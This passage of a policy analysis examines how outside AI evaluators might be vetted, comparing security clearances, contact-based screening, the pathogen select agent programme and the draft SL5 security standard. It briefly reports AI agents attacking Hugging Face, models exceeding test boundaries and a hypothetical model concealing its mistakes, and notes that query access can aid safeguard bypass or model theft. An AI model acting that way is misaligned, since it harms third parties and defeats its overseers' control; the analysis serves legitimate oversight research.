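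Citizenship is a poor measure of that risk. A naturalized American from China whose parents live in Shanghai is about as easy to threaten as a permanent resident whose parents live on the same street. The clearance system already has a way to judge family ties case by case, under its guideline on foreign influence, but only citizens can apply for a clearance.

The government also vets foreigners individually when it has a reason to admit them. GAO reports that the Defense Department vetted 29,305 cases of foreign military students and their accompanying relatives between October 2019 and March 2023. The department recorded concerns in 103 cases and denied nine, or about one in 3,300. These figures are good evidence that individual vetting is practical. They aren't good evidence that it is accurate, because the students' own governments had chosen them and the figures don't show how many threats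 the vetting missed.

### Four researchers

Suppose four people want to study whether a withheld model deceives its users. The developer can either require a clearance or adapt the arms-export rule and screen everyone for contacts. The table shows how each option would affect the four people, and how Lutnick's June 12 letter would have affected them.

| Researcher | Clearance | June 12 order | Contact-based screening |
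|---|---|---|---|
| US professor | Eligible, with a sponsor | Not covered | Questions about travel and co-authors |
| British evaluator in London | Not eligible | Covered | Probably passes |
| Indian national on a US work visa | Not eligible | Covered | Probably passes |
| Chinese national with US permanent residence | Not eligible before naturalisation | Not covered | Closer review, perhaps limited access |

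The professor is a citizen with a co-author in Beijing who attends a conference in China most years. To get a clearance, the professor would need a sponsor with classified work, and this study involves none. A cleared contractor's employee must then report foreign travel and contacts under the Code of Federal Regulations. Contact-based screening would cover the same travel and contacts without the sponsor or the wait. If the co-author is an ordinary academic who publishes everything, the professor should pass. Someone who also drew a salary from a Chinese university would have more to explain, and a nationality rule would not reveal that salary.

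The British evaluator works for a small group with no government contracts, so they probably have no British clearance that the United States could recognise. Under the arms-export rule, regular employees who are nationals only of NATO or European Union members, or of a few other friendly countries, can skip the screening if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. A developer that copied this exemption could admit the evaluator almost at once. It would not cover a colleague who also had an Iranian passport, or a freelance researcher with no employer. Because the exemption is based on nationality, it would admit a Briton with business interests in Shenzhen without any check on those interests, so a developer would do better to ask everyone about their contacts.

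The Indian national works for an evaluation group in San Francisco and has no ties to restricted countries. This researcher could not get a Limited Access Authorization, because the study needs no classified information and many citizens could do it. Contact-based screening should be quick, since India is not on the restricted list. The developer would still have to keep the researcher away from tests likely to produce controlled weapons information, or apply for a deemed-export licence. The researcher would have lost access to both models on June 12. Two weeks later, someone with an approved employer could have regained access to Mythos 5, but the government's list was for operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, not evaluation groups.

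The Chinese national with permanent residence is the hardest case, because export law and the clearance system conflict. Export law does not count a permanent resident as a "foreign person", so this researcher would need no deemed-export licence. Lutnick's order did not cover them either, although they lost access along with everyone else in Anthropic's shutdown. The clearance system, however, excludes them completely. If their parents live in Chengdu and they visit every year, contact-based screening would at least lead to further questions, such as whether any relatives work for the state, whether the researcher has financial interests in China, and whether anyone has approached them about their work.

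If the answers were reassuring but the developer still worried about pressure on the parents, it could let the researcher query the model at the developer's office, log everything and give them no access to the weights. Five years after getting permanent residence, the researcher could normally apply for citizenship. An agency could then sponsor them for a clearance once they were a citizen, though their parents would still be living in Chengdu.

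## Critics of developers and of government: leverage, secrecy and appeal

The people who control access can keep out a researcher with US citizenship and a clean record if they dislike what the researcher writes. A developer or agency may never nominate a critic, the government may deny or revoke the critic's clearance, or the critic may get access on terms that prevent publication. A critic whom the government refuses can usually get a hearing, but one who is never nominated has almost no remedy.

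### Being left off the list

A person who is refused a clearance can ask for a review, but a researcher without a sponsor has no decision to contest. If a developer, or a contractor working for it, chose which evaluators to nominate, it could leave out its critics without giving a reason, and nothing in the government's records would look unusual.

One list of testers with no critics on it is weak evidence that a developer excluded them. Suppose 20 groups can test a model, and five of them have published harsh findings about its developer. A developer that picked four groups at random would miss all five critics about 28 percent of the time. It would miss them for four models in a row less than 1 percent of the time, so a run like that is unlikely to be chance. Outsiders can't run this check, because it requires lists of both the applicants and the groups chosen, and developers don't publish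 both.

The documented disputes mostly involve people testing products that anyone could buy. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned a new account he opened to continue testing. It doesn't appear to have explained either ban, but it added a term threatening users who tried to infringe copyright. Since Southen's tests worked by getting the model to infringe copyright, the company could argue that it was enforcing its rules.

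In September 2024 OpenAI emailed warnings to users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who ran AI bug-bounty programmes at Mozilla, complained that the threat of a ban hindered his safety testing. OpenAI had said when it launched o1 that it hid the reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Companies often promise not to punish people who test ordinary software for flaws in good faith, an arrangement called a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI researchers lack comparable protection. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, relayed proposals for an AI safe harbour in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). It also concluded that security and privacy risks make it necessary to vet researchers before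 they see some parts of a system.

A safe harbour doesn't give researchers access to a withheld model, because the developer decides whom to invite. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research investigated. In a September letter to Sam Altman, Congressman Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access. They could not see all of the models' output and could examine only events between June 26 and July 13, so they couldn't look into what agents had reportedly done in May. OpenAI had cited their work when answering his earlier questions. Although OpenAI had chosen the investigators, METR still listed as an open question whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

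Limits like these are common. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators often get limited time, information and access to the model, regardless of what they have written before. Developers also have a security reason to be careful. On August 4 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries.

None of these cases shows a developer refusing an evaluator because of a critical report, and nothing suggests that OpenAI singled out critics when people lost their Daybreak access in August. But such a refusal would be hard to document, because the developer can always cite capacity or security, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited next time has a good reason to keep quiet.

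### Oppenheimer, Greene and Egan

The most famous clearance case concerned J. Robert Oppenheimer, whose advice to the government had become unwelcome. He had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 he argued against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his clearance, citing his Communist friends and relatives, a false story he had told security officers during the war, and his stance on the hydrogen bomb. Officials had known about most of his associations when the commission cleared him in 1947.

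Oppenheimer received written charges and a hearing that lasted about four weeks. But the FBI was tapping his phone and passing on his conversations with his lawyers. The lawyers had no clearances, so they had to leave the room during secret testimony. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract would have expired anyway. Its majority relied on his character and associations, and denied holding his opinions on the bomb against him. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She could do this 55 years after his death only because the commission had kept a record of what it did and why.

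William Greene's case did more for ordinary contractors. Greene was general manager of a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist associations, many of them connected with his former wife. The company couldn't employ him without a clearance, and he ended up as a draftsman on about a quarter of his old salary. Officials had relied on informants he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court ruled that neither the president nor Congress had authorised such a procedure, but did not decide whether the Constitution would allow it.

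President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which gives contractors' employees a written statement of reasons, a chance to reply and, in most cases, a chance to question the witnesses against them. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals still works under that order. An evaluator employed by a cleared contractor would have these rights. An evaluator who advised an agency directly could reply and appeal under Executive Order 12968, but that order doesn't provide for questioning witnesses.

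Courts seldom re-examine the result of such a hearing. The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of past convictions and a drinking problem, and then dismissed him. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not decide whether the refusal was justified. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that agencies are better placed to predict who might reveal secrets.

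Some judges have applied *Egan* even where the worker alleged prejudice or retaliation. Mahmoud Hegab, a budget analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, alleged that the agency had revoked his clearance because of his wife's Muslim faith, her views and her job at an Islamic organisation. A federal judge dismissed his suit, ruling that courts could not review the decision even if its basis was unconstitutional (Federation of American Scientists' *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is “Prohibited”*). In April 2026 a federal appeals court relied on *Egan* to reject a former Homeland Security worker's claim that officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for complaints of disability discrimination (Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026)). Other judges have been more willing to hear constitutional claims, and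 in *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring them.

### Revocations since 2025

In 2025 President Trump began to revoke the clearances of people who had opposed him, without the usual process. One was Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers and needs to see classified information for that work. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), the Director of National Intelligence announced the revocation on social media. On March 22 Trump then included Zaid in a list of people whose access was "no longer in the national interest".

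Zaid sued and won a preliminary injunction in December 2025. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* summarises why Judge Amir Ali found that *Egan* did not bar review. Ali reasoned that a court could review the way the government had revoked Zaid's clearance, without any individual process, even though courts may not second-guess an agency's prediction about whether someone is a risk. He found it likely that the government had retaliated against Zaid for representing its opponents and had deprived him of his profession without due process. *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (Cappelletti, 2025) reported that the injunction covers Zaid but not the other 14 people named in the memorandum.

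An evaluator would find Zaid's victory hard to repeat. Zaid could show the judge a published list with his name on it and three decades of work that depended on access to classified information. An evaluator who lost a clearance quietly would have no such list, and one who could still test unclassified models would struggle to argue that they had lost their profession.

The order against Chris Krebs may worry evaluation groups more. Krebs had led the federal cybersecurity agency and contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In April 2025 Trump revoked his clearance and suspended, pending a review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with him, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned from the company within days. If officials treated an evaluation group this way, the whole staff could lose their access because one director spoke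 out.

Trump's orders against the law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey also targeted their clearances. Four lower courts struck the orders down (Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*). The Justice Department moved to drop its appeals but then decided to continue them, and the appeals court allowed it (Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*).

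At a hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer argued that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason is race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*). James Pearce, a lawyer at the Washington Litigation Group, thought the clearance provisions were among the Justice Department's best chances of a partial win, and one of the three judges questioned whether precedent left the court room to rule on them. In Zaid's case, the department argues that only the executive branch can decide who sees secrets (Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026)). The Clearinghouse still listed that case as ongoing in late July, and neither appeal appears to have been decided since.

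The revocations have continued. In August 2026 the government revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, alleging that he had disclosed sensitive information about the jet Qatar gave Trump. Kendall denies disclosing anything classified and told CNN he would sue, according to the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) reported that others who had lost clearances would join him.

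### What an admitted critic may publish

Developers can control publication by contract. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of its report because the company had shared sensitive information. METR said its other published reports had not been subject to this requirement. The disclosure let readers take OpenAI's influence into account.

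Developers have also restricted what former employees can say, some of whom later become evaluators or critics. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing staff to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former staff from the restriction. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained a similar clause, and said it would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns.

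A clearance requires a much stronger promise of secrecy. The non-disclosure agreement lasts for life unless the government releases the signer, and a breach can lead to prison. Some kinds of access also require a cleared evaluator to submit work for review before publishing it.

| Source of the duty | What the evaluator must submit | Deadline for a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard clearance agreement | Anything the evaluator is unsure about, to confirm that it is unclassified | None |
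| Agreement for compartmented intelligence | Any writing that may contain or derive from such intelligence, even fiction | 30 working days |
| Classified contract | Information about the contract, even if unclassified | None in the contractors' rulebook |

Skipping a required review is a violation in itself, even if no secret gets out. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a critical book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review, although he had signed a promise to do so. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court still awarded the government everything he had earned from it, without hearing oral argument.

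Five former officials challenged the whole review system in *Edgar v. Haines*, complaining of vague standards and long delays. One of them, the former CIA analyst Melvin Goodman, had waited about 11 months for the agency to review a book that criticised it. A federal appeals court upheld the system in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

These rules could do more damage than a refusal to an evaluator that is useful because it reports to the public. Suppose a group uses classified questions to test what a model knows about nuclear weapons, and under the same contract finds that the model conceals its mistakes. That finding contains no secrets, but the group would need the agency's approval to publish it. A reply that took 30 working days would take up more than a quarter of the five months between Fable 5 and its successor. The group would also have to follow the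 agency's decision, whereas researchers in the voluntary review of cryptography papers could ignore the NSA's advice.

The group could avoid most of the problem by doing the unclassified work under a separate agreement with the developer. Its staff would still have to remember where they had learned each fact, and a careful person will leave out any fact whose source is in doubt. Readers can't see what is missing, and if the agency also refused to let the group mention the contract, they wouldn't know to ask whether anything had been left out.

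A cleared evaluator who finds something dangerous can still lawfully report it to Congress or to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, because the standard agreement leaves intact the laws that protect such reports. Reporting may be enough if officials can fix the problem themselves, but it is much less useful when the problem is that officials favor the model.

### Where official vetting treats critics better

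None of the thirteen adjudicative guidelines makes criticism of a company or the government a ground for denial. Congress has also barred officials from revoking a clearance in reprisal for a lawful whistleblowing report, though that protection doesn't extend to an ordinary article or blog post. Unlike the developer, adjudicators have no commercial interest in whether an evaluator's report on a model is favorable.

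Contractors' hearings also look like a real legal process. In *ISCR Case No. 24-01243* (Curry, 2026), an administrative judge ruled on an applicant with money problems. Each side had a lawyer, and the judge explained in writing how he had weighed the cause of the problems and the steps the applicant had taken to resolve them. The hearings office posts such decisions without the applicant's name, so later applicants can learn how judges apply the guidelines. People who fail OpenAI's identity check get no comparable process.

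The president's own revocations bypassed these protections, but they have reached few people. Trump's March 2025 list named 15 people, and he revoked the clearances of 37 more that August, which together is about one in 75,000 of the roughly four million people under continuous vetting. That rate is reassuring for an unknown academic who has done nothing more contentious than criticise a chatbot in a paper. Such a researcher would probably get a fairer hearing from an adjudicator than from the chatbot's developer. The rate is much less reassuring for someone in a public argument with the White House, because nearly all the people on the lists came from that much smaller group.

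### Whether a second gatekeeper helps

Government vetting would end critics' dependence on developers for access only if developers had to admit the people the government approved. Developers in the United States don't have to, so under a clearance requirement critics would need approval from both the government and the developer. If each independently rejected one critic in five, 36 percent of critics would be shut out when both approvals were required, and 4 percent when either was enough.

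The government could also turn people away for different reasons than a developer would. A developer has a motive to avoid evaluators who find its model dangerous, but officials who have just restricted a model have a motive to avoid evaluators who find it safe. In June 2026 Anthropic brought in an outside expert to assess Amazon's findings about Fable 5. The expert had helped the Defense Department create its bug-bounty programme and sat on several government advisory boards. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the administration cast this person as a "radical Democrat".

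Officials may also be in a dispute with the developer. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two fell out over the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic* (Ahmadi, 2026) quotes Judge Rita Lin's ruling in August that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a separate case (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). An evaluator whose clearance depended on the Pentagon would have found it awkward to publish anything about Claude that summer, whether favourable or not.

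Some proposals would replace dependence on developers with dependence on the government. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggested that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's standards for assessing advanced models. These centres take no money from developers because their agreements with their sponsoring agencies restrict outside work. That makes them independent of developers such as OpenAI, but an agency that disliked their conclusions would still control their budget. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This would help more with the problem of nominations, because a group left off the list could at least ask which criterion it had failed.

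The European Union comes closer to offering critics a separate route to access. RUSI points out that the AI Act, a published law, lets the EU's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. Those experts would still need the office's approval, and RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. But a developer would have less to gain by refusing a group that might return with the office's authority. Executive Order 14409 gives American officials no such power over developers, so a similar arrangement in the United States would probably need an act of Congress.

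## Screening without a clearance: the pathogen programme and proposals for AI

The US government already vets researchers whose work is dangerous but not classified. Anyone who wants to handle anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or certain other pathogens and toxins, which American law calls select agents, must first pass an FBI records check. Applicants do not need to do classified work and usually do not need US citizenship. This makes the select agent programme the closest existing model for vetting AI researchers, though AI developers have no exact equivalent to locking a pathogen in a laboratory freezer.

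### How the FBI checks a scientist

The laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run together, and appoint a responsible official before any of its scientists can apply. The programme's *Security Risk Assessments* describes the next steps. The official submits the name of each person who needs access, and the programme issues that person an identifying number. The applicant fills in a form, the official reviews and signs it, and the laboratory sends it with two fingerprint cards to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group.

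According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), analysts search criminal, court, immigration and terrorism records, mental health records from the military and veterans' systems, Canadian police data, and the FBI's own classified files. They look for particular facts and don't assess character, so large debts or a foreign spouse would not disqualify a scientist.

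The automatic bars listed in the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* include a conviction or pending indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge, unlawful presence in the country, commitment to a mental institution and membership of a terrorist organisation. The programme may also refuse anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of being an agent of a foreign power. This discretionary ground is the closest to the counterintelligence warning that AI developers can't get on their own.

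The rules on foreigners are much looser than those for clearances. The law bars citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, unless they are permanent residents. China is not on that list, so a Chinese microbiologist with a valid visa can get approval to work with anthrax. However, applicants must be in the United States, so a similar rule for AI would exclude an evaluator working from London.

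An approval lasts up to three years. During that time the FBI receives automatic notice of arrests, and a Homeland Security system alerts the bureau if a foreign-born scientist's fingerprints appear again. The identifying number belongs to the scientist, who can be added to another laboratory's registration without a new assessment. AI developers, by contrast, each check the same researcher separately.

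The FBI doesn't appear to publish how long an assessment takes. It tells people to apply for renewal within the 90 days before their approval expires, which suggests most cases take less than three months. A laboratory can ask for a faster decision if it has good cause, and the programme's examples include a short visit by a prominent researcher. A six-week evaluation of an AI model would be a similar case.

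Someone who is refused has 180 days to appeal in writing and remains barred in the meantime. The appeal must state its factual basis, which is easier than in a clearance case because most grounds for refusal are matters of fact. It is much easier to show that a conviction belongs to someone else than to prove good judgment. An inspection by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General found that the programme provided a clear standard for access.

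Few people fail the FBI's assessment. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, about 0.6 percent. Renewals count as new assessments, so the share of individuals refused must be higher. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. It barred 17 in 2023. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 institutions held approvals. At the FBI's cumulative rate, about 11 of 2,000 AI researchers would fail the same check.

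These figures show that the government can check thousands of scientists for unclassified work without turning many away. Whether the check stops attackers is unclear, because nobody knows if any of the 500 meant harm. The programme also reports that registered laboratories have caused no known illness among the public since 2003, but sealed cabinets and protective suits have contributed at least as much to that record as the FBI's checks.

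### Bruce Ivins

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing charges.

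The case never went to trial. A National Academies committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, the clearance system failed. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, which read his medical records with a judge's permission, reported in 2011 that he already had a diagnosable mental illness when the Army hired him. He had told a therapist about wanting to poison someone. The panel thought his history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance if the Army had known about it, and that the information was available to anyone who pursued it.

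The select agent check, which began after the attacks, would not have stopped Ivins either. It screens for people whom a court or hospital has committed to an institution, and he had sought treatment voluntarily. He evidently passed, because he kept his access to anthrax until late 2007. Checking applicants against a fixed list of grounds is quick and fair to them, but it will miss a dangerous person with a clean record.

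The government responded with a second layer of vetting. Rules issued in 2012 put the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, in a top tier. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and for as long as it lasts, and must give staff a way to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. Each institution designs its own procedure. There seem to be no public figures on how many people the laboratories have turned away or caught through this vetting.

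In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, opposed a national reliability programme for these scientists. It found little evidence that such programmes could predict who would become a threat, and it worried about driving people out of the field. The first objection applies less to a requirement that colleagues report concerns, because reporting responds to what people do and doesn't try to predict it. But reporting works best where people see one another every day for years, as at Fort Detrick, and a visiting AI evaluator may leave before anyone notices anything odd.

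### Whether researchers left the field

The best evidence on this question comes from Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws did not restrict.

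More papers appeared, more people wrote them and newcomers entered the field faster than before, probably because the government was spending much more on biodefence. Research did not become concentrated in a few large institutions, although some had feared it would. But authors also left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen among those who studied *Klebsiella*. Federal research spending per paper rose between twofold and fivefold.

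The study can't separate the effect of FBI checks from that of registration, inspections and secure buildings, because they all began at the same time. The checks, which involve two fingerprint cards and a form that scientists resubmit every three years, can't plausibly account for much of a fivefold increase in cost. If the same pattern held for AI, vetting researchers would cost much less than building secure places for them to work. Generous funding also hid some of the losses, and independent AI evaluators can't count on similar funding.

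### Five levels of sensitivity

AI security specialists have begun to design private equivalents. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of rules for protecting AI models against theft by the most capable states. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024. Security staff from several leading developers took part, and the acknowledgements include OpenAI's and Anthropic's security chiefs or their deputies.

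Under the draft, a developer would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office jobs to the custodians of a model's weights. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and the developer would check the answers against sources a company may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the developer would also interview the person and their referees. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

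Higher levels also carry more duties. At the third level, people must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs. At the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and custodians at the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Guideline L and the reporting rules for cleared people cover many of the same matters, but here the employer would enforce these duties by contract.

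Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it could ever be enough against a state. A company can't search intelligence files. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while lying on a private copy of it would usually lead only to the loss of a job. They also haven't settled how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard, which is a large gap because many of the relevant people are foreign.

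State law restricts what a company can do even with the information it can get. In California, an employer that uses an outside firm to investigate a job candidate must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers and get written permission. The candidate can also request a copy of the firm's report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel describe the problem and suggest that Congress override such rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

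It is less clear how the California law would apply to a visiting evaluator whom the developer isn't hiring. The evaluator's own employer would still have to follow the law, and is usually too small to have a legal department.

### Matching the check to the access

Khawam and Schnabel propose scaling the check to the harm a person could do, as the government does for its own jobs. Most of a developer's staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test for weapons or hacking abilities, would have their contacts with restricted countries reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire based on the clearance guidelines and undergo continuous vetting. The proposal covers foreign employees of developers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on who employs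 the researcher.

The RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues does cover outsiders. The authors held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, from developers, evaluation groups, government and elsewhere. From these they built a matrix that rates each kind of access as a low, medium or high risk for each kind of harm. This is part of it:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Using it to cause harm |
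|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | High |

The matrix's ratings are expert judgments, intended as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Even so, the experts gave query access, which is often assumed to be safe, a high threat rating for bypassing safeguards and a medium one for theft, since a patient user can train an imitation of the model on its answers.

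Hurel and colleagues then list controls for seven kinds of risk. They include screening of people under only two, theft and harmful use, alongside many other measures such as logging, secure hardware, automatic expiry of logins and an assessment of the evaluator's own security. The list has no separate entry for tampering, even though they rate the power to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access. Under jailbreaks, they suggest confining any retraining to an isolated copy, which would partly fill that gap.

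### The case for clearances at the top

Some people think private vetting can never be enough for staff closest to a model's weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for this view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, which he thought would make the models and the methods behind them a decisive military asset. He argued that China would therefore use its best spies to steal them, and that companies could not stop this on their own. He wanted research staff to work in secure rooms, hold security clearances and accept constant monitoring, with the government's help.

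The argument for clearances is strongest for people who have custody of weights for years. Foreign intelligence services have reason to spend time recruiting them, and clearances work best on long-term employees like them, since most spies turn after they are hired. A clearance also addresses the weakness that Thiergart and colleagues concede, because only the government can check its own intelligence files.

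In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Nevo shares the concern about state-level theft but asks for less. Nevo wants the federal cybersecurity agency to work with DCSA on a screening process for AI staff that doesn't slow hiring too much. Nevo also recommends faster clearances for key people in the industry, but so that officials can share classified warnings with them, not to certify that they may hold a model's weights.

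Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Its rules require a nuclear power plant to investigate people before letting them into its protected areas without an escort. The plant checks their work history, credit and criminal record, has them assessed psychologically and trains supervisors to notice changes in behaviour. Most of these workers never see a classified document. A similar rule for AI would require developers to run checks that they now run at some legal risk.

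The government has so far moved only part of the way towards Aschenbrenner's position. NSPM-11 offers willing companies help with vetting, and the NSA has considered clearances for cryptographic work, but no general rule requires the people who guard a commercial model's weights to be cleared. The task force behind the SL5 Standard wants developers to be able to reach that level of security by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* judged that AI would probably be automating AI research before then. Commentary on ClearanceJobs argues that a secure AI programme is impossible without cleared staff, though the site's business depends on cleared workers.

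Even if Aschenbrenner is right about employees, outside researchers may not need clearances. A developer can hardly train a model without giving some employees control of the weights, but it can let outside researchers study the model without that control.

### Letting the room do some of the vetting

The pathogen rules require less vetting of visitors who have less opportunity to take dangerous material. The Federal Select Agent Program defines access as the ability to gain possession of an agent. Someone without approval may enter the laboratory if an approved person escorts them continuously and they can't get hold of anything dangerous. Even someone the FBI has barred may enter if the laboratory locks the agents away, logs the visit and supplies an escort.

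An AI developer can do something similar with a no-export environment, in which a researcher works on the developer's machines and can't copy files out. This would have prevented the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023. A background check on each recipient would probably not have prevented it, because there is no sign that whoever uploaded the files had a suspicious past.

The SL5 Standard adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. Copying one terabyte of weights over a connection that carries one megabit per second would take about 93 days of continuous use, so a visitor on a six-week stay could copy less than half, even if nobody noticed the constant traffic. The right limit depends on the size of the model, and the draft doesn't set one. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing traffic in this way.

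The draft also requires two authorised people to be present in the most sensitive areas and to approve critical operations on the weights, which limits what one dishonest person can do alone. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, so that a stolen password doesn't keep working after a project ends. Khawam and Schnabel point out that logging who opened which file is not enough for AI, since a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. A developer also has to log the questions put to the model and its answers.

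Outsiders in a fully sealed facility would need constant escort by someone at the highest sensitivity level, which would tie up scarce staff. The draft also bans interactive programming in the areas that hold the weights, so every piece of code must pass testing and get a digital signature before it runs there. Researchers who study a model's internals usually choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last one. Under those rules, a six-week visit might yield only a few days' worth of ordinary experiments.

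Strict logging also weakens the evaluator's independence. A developer that can read every query learns how the evaluator's tests work and could train its next model to pass them. A developer that checks every file before it leaves can delay a finding it dislikes. An outside party, perhaps a university or a government laboratory, could keep the logs sealed and open them only if there were signs of misuse, but somebody would have to pay for this and both sides would have to trust that party.

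### A graded scheme

The pathogen programme and the AI proposals fit together fairly well. The scheme below takes its fixed grounds and portable approval from the pathogen rules, its increasingly strict checks from Khawam and Schnabel and from Thiergart and colleagues, and most of its controls from Hurel and colleagues.

| What the researcher can do | Check on the person | Controls on the work |
|---|---|---|
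| Query a withheld model that has its usual safeguards | Identity and watch lists | Logs, a cap on queries, an expiry date |
| Query a version without refusals, or test for weapons and hacking abilities | Fixed grounds, a review of contacts, any government warning | The above, plus a short access window and no export of dangerous answers |
| Read internals through the developer's tools | The same | The developer's machines, with no copying of weights |
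| Change a model | The same, plus interviews with referees | An isolated copy, destroyed afterwards |
| Move raw weights or switch off a live model's safeguards | Full questionnaire, interviews and continuous vetting, or a clearance | Two people present; rarely open to outsiders |

Most outside research would fall in the first three rows, where nobody needs a sponsor, a particular citizenship or a secure building. Researchers could also get approval before a model existed. Someone who passed the check in January 2026 would have been ready for every model released that year, whereas an applicant for a Top Secret clearance would have waited until about September. The pathogen rules would need one change so that approval outlasts each project. Under those rules, a scientist whose laboratory ends their access may have to start again, and evaluators work for a few weeks at a time.

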